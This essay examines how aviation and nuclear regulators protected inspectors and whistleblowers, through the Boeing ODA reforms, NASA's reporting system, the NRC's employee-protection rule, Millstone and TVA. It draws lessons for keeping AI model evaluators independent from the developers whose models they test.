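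The figures since 2022 are easier to compare, and they fell by about a third in two years. That is probably a real improvement, although Boeing commissioned the surveys. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor behind the 2022 survey, told The Spokesman-Review that about 20% of employees fear retaliation in similar surveys of large multinationals. Boeing's 24% was close to that, but even 20% seems too high for employees who check aircraft for the government.

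Formal reports capture only part of the problem. About 600 people answered the 2024 survey, and 8.9% of them, or more than 50, perceived interference within a year. The FAA received 34 allegations over more than two years. Some of the incidents described in the survey may have been too minor to meet the legal definition. Even so, a regulator that relied on formal reports would have missed most of what unit members experienced, which is a good argument for surveying AI evaluators, and the employees who deal with them, every year.

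The 2020 act also set up a panel of experts, which interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, credits Boeing's reorganisation with reducing the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still punish unit members through their pay or their place in the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some unit members said that after raising concerns they were given new assignments they had not asked for. Others had officially been assigned a new, more independent supervisor but still reported to the old one.

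Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether its reforms were working. Its employees doubted that its internal reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers, who might have to investigate complaints about their own departments. Boeing has since stopped assigning reports to the direct manager of the employee who filed them. Reports more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Boeing attributes this to growing trust, but a door plug had also blown out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, which gave employees more reason to report problems.

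The panel worked under constraints familiar to AI evaluators. Its members had to sign a confidentiality agreement with Boeing, which kept proprietary information out of their report and prevented them from using assistants. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel still reached critical conclusions, and the FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

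### The 2025 fine and the power to certify

The clearest evidence that the ban has not worked is that Boeing interfered with a unit member again. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed penalties of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The penalties also covered hundreds of quality violations and two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certification. The FAA did not say how much of the total was for interference.

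Boeing paid the $3.1 million fine in full in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". Boeing's 2024 revenue supports his point, since the company took in about that much every 25 minutes. The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory authority, so Congress is partly responsible for the

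size of the fine. Pressure to hurry also affected more than one employee. In a May 2024 company survey, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

The FAA had a much stronger measure than fines. Boeing cannot deliver an airliner without an airworthiness certificate, and unit members used to issue these certificates. The FAA took back this power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA managers thought unit members were most likely to come under pressure during the final checks before delivery. The FAA's own inspectors now did these checks on a schedule the FAA set, so Boeing could no longer present an aircraft to a unit member shortly before a delivery deadline, and it had little means of threatening a federal inspector's pay or promotion.

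The FAA handled the return of this power to Boeing less well. An FAA official told the Senate Commerce Committee that before delegating work to Boeing, the agency wanted incidents of undue pressure kept to a minimum and properly investigated. But the managers who first proposed letting Boeing issue certificates again, in August 2023, did not know about the open investigations into such pressure. The door plug blew out before senior officials had approved the proposal. In late September 2025, two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again.

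For the next several months, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it gave Boeing back full authority to issue them. The test was sensible, because if pressure had been leading unit members to approve bad aircraft, the findings in Boeing's weeks should have differed from those in the FAA's. But everyone at Boeing knew about the comparison, so managers had a strong reason to behave well until it ended.

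AI regulators could run a similar comparison without waiting for a licensing system. A government institute could repeat a random sample of the tests done by evaluators that developers had chosen, to see whether those evaluators were consistently more lenient than the institute. It would have to do this indefinitely, and developers should not know in advance which tests it would repeat.

The ban seems to have helped somewhat, but more than two and a half years after it became law, a Boeing employee still pressed a unit member over a delivery. Giving the decision to people Boeing did not employ addressed the problem more directly.

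### A channel for honest mistakes

Aviation's most admired reporting system collects safety reports from pilots and has little to do with interference. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks before, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began receiving the reports instead in 1976.

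NASA has no power over pilots and no reason to want to punish them. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from each report in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and they send the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter as proof of filing. In return for a report within ten days, the FAA agrees not to fine the reporter or suspend his licence. The immunity has limits:

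- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the reporter was unfit to fly.
- The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still put the violation on the reporter's record. Even with these limits, the system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million in total. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

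NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works because the reporter is usually the person who made the mistake, so he knows what happened and gains protection by admitting it. NASA mainly looks for patterns, such as many crews misreading the same chart. It therefore doesn't have to decide who was right, and it can remove the names of the pilot and the airline without losing much information.

NASA's reporting system is poorly suited to deliberate obstruction. Someone who reports a swapped model has done nothing wrong, so they need protection from their employer rather than immunity from a regulator. An investigator would also need the identifying details that NASA removes from reports. The manager who ordered the swap should not get immunity. If the swap were a crime, NASA's rules would require the agency to give the authorities the report with the reporter's name on it.

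A NASA-style system could still be useful for AI. An engineer who accidentally connected an evaluator to the wrong version of a model might report it within ten days if doing so protected her and her company from a fine. That protection would also make honest developers less wary of agreeing to evaluations. A developer that discovered a mix-up and didn't report it would find it harder to claim later that the mistake was innocent.

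### The nuclear rule and the allegation programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and has long stationed inspectors at the plants. Its employee-protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars reactor operators and their contractors from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern with the NRC or the employer, refusing to break the rules, or testifying. An employee who suffers retaliation can separately ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay, under the contributing-factor test. The employee has 180 days to file, twice as long as Sarbanes-Oxley allowed when Moberly studied it.

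The NRC can fine an operator or contractor that retaliates, or suspend or revoke an operator's licence, but it cannot award the employee anything. It treats retaliation as more serious the more senior the manager responsible. Under a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.5, it can bar people who commit deliberate misconduct from all the work it licenses, often for several years. The employee-protection rule also prohibits gag clauses in employment contracts and settlements, so an operator can't pay an employee to keep information from the NRC when it settles her claim.

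Anyone can send the NRC an allegation, including people who have never worked in the industry. The agency normally writes back within about 30 days to confirm what it understands the concern to be. A review board decides whether to send an inspector, open an investigation or ask the operator to look into it, and the agency later tells the person who raised the concern what it found. In the invented case, the researcher could use a channel like this one, but he might not be protected afterwards, because the NRC's rule mainly covers employees of operators and their contractors.

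The NRC received around 600 allegations a year in the early 2010s and perhaps half as many by 2020. It has generally substantiated a minority of the technical concerns and only a small fraction of the retaliation complaints. Allegations may have fallen because plants became safer, because several closed, or because workers lost faith in the programme, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone. The low substantiation rate for retaliation complaints is also ambiguous, but it fits the pattern in finance and at the FAA.

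Mediation also lowers the number of retaliation findings. Since 2004 the NRC has offered employees and operators a mediator before it investigates a complaint. If they settle, the NRC checks the agreement for gag clauses and usually closes the case without deciding whether retaliation occurred. The employee may get money or her job back in months instead of years, which she may well prefer. But her colleagues never learn whether the manager retaliated, and he may still be supervising them.

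Critics also object to the NRC's practice of sending technical concerns back to the operator to investigate. This saves inspectors' time, and the operator often knows the equipment best. But it can reveal who raised the concern if only a few people knew about the problem.

### Millstone

The NRC's power over licences mattered most at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut run by Northeast Utilities. In 1992 an engineer there, George Galatis, realised that one reactor was routinely moving all its fuel into the cooling pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third. He spent years trying to persuade the company to fix this and petitioned the NRC in August 1995. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff had known about the practice for years and not stopped it.

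The NRC had already fined the company $100,000 in 1993 over its treatment of another engineer, Paul Blanch, who had raised concerns about faulty instruments. The fine evidently did not change the company enough. *Time* put Galatis's story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut, as inspectors found more and more places where the plant did not match its design documents.

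The NRC then refused to let any of the reactors restart without its commissioners' approval. In October 1996 it ordered the company to draw up a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent organisation, subject to NRC approval, to oversee the plan. The overseers interviewed workers and reported on whether the workers felt able to speak up. To restart its reactors, the company had to convince outsiders that its managers had stopped punishing employees for speaking up, as well as repair equipment.

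One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest up to then. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including making false statements to the NRC about the training of reactor operators, and agreed to pay $10 million. The shutdown cost the company more than $1 billion in repairs and replacement electricity, and the NRC's fine was about 0.2% of that amount.

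Most of the cost came from the technical problems, so Millstone does not prove that the NRC would close a plant for retaliation alone. The outcome also did little for Galatis, who left the industry. But the order on employees' concerns is the best precedent for making a company's permission to operate depend on how it treats its critics. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer that had punished an evaluator could not release its next model until an independent organisation had interviewed its staff and evaluators in private.

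### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In a more recent case, the regime worked more slowly and less was at stake. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs three nuclear plants. In March 2016 the NRC told TVA that reactor operators at one of them, Watts Bar, did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The NRC calls this a "chilled work environment" and can warn a company about one without proving that anybody suffered retaliation.

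In August 2020 the NRC proposed to fine TVA $606,942 for retaliating against two former employees who had raised concerns. It also ordered a five-year ban from the industry for one of the executives involved. The fine was twice the maximum for a single violation on a single day. TVA had annual revenue of roughly $10 billion, so the ban was more likely than the fine to worry other managers. Both TVA and the executive contested the NRC's findings.

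In November 2020, the NRC proposed fining TVA another $903,471 over how it restarted a reactor at Watts Bar in November 2015, including for giving the NRC inaccurate information about the episode. This is closer to the case of the swapped model, since TVA had misled the people checking it.

Contested cases can last even longer. In 2000 the NRC fined TVA $110,000 over an employee who had lost his job in 1996. A licensing board cut the fine to $44,000 in 2003, and in 2004, eight years after he lost his job, the commissioners sent part of the case back for further argument. Companies and individuals are entitled to challenge a penalty, and a five-year ban is serious enough to deserve a proper hearing, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in eight years.

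Regulators with the power to ban people can also ban the wrong ones. By 2002, acid had eaten almost through a reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operator had misled the NRC about its inspections. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million and barred an engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, for five years. A jury later convicted him of concealing information. He said he had lost his job for pressing the company to clean and inspect the lid. A junior employee who signs a false document is easier to identify than the manager who made clear what it should say. Legislators who want AI laws to bar individuals should therefore concentrate on people with authority over the evaluation.

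### What inspectors and licences added to the right to sue

John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, complained to both the FAA and the Labor Department. In 2017 the FAA confirmed some of his concerns, including that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and ordered the company to correct the problems. The FAA could do this without deciding why Boeing had treated him as it did. His retaliation claim, which depended on that question, was still awaiting a hearing when he died in March 2024, seven years after he filed it.

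In a retaliation lawsuit, the court decides whether the company harmed the reporter because of the report. Inspectors mainly add a way to check whether the report was right, even if the reporter is anonymous, missed a deadline or would lose in court. If someone reported a swapped model, an inspector with access to the connection records might confirm it or rule it out in an afternoon.

Licensing power gives regulators leverage that lawsuits and ordinary fines do not. Boeing needed certificates to deliver aircraft, and Northeast Utilities needed permission to restart its reactors, so delay hurt both companies far more than any penalty did. The NRC used that leverage better because it made the treatment of employees an explicit condition of restarting Millstone, whereas the FAA justified returning Boeing's certificates mainly by production quality. The FAA kept some pressure on Boeing by renewing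 its wider delegation for three years at a time instead of the customary five.

Neither regulator did much for the person who reported. Employees still had to go to the Labor Department for compensation, so they still needed the right to sue. They also depended on the regulator's willingness to listen. NRC staff had tolerated the refuelling practice that Galatis reported, and the FAA's expert panel heard of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit members, who were Boeing employees acting on the government's behalf, and the FAA's own oversight team. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question. An AI regulator should go a little further and give evaluators written reasons whenever it overrules them.
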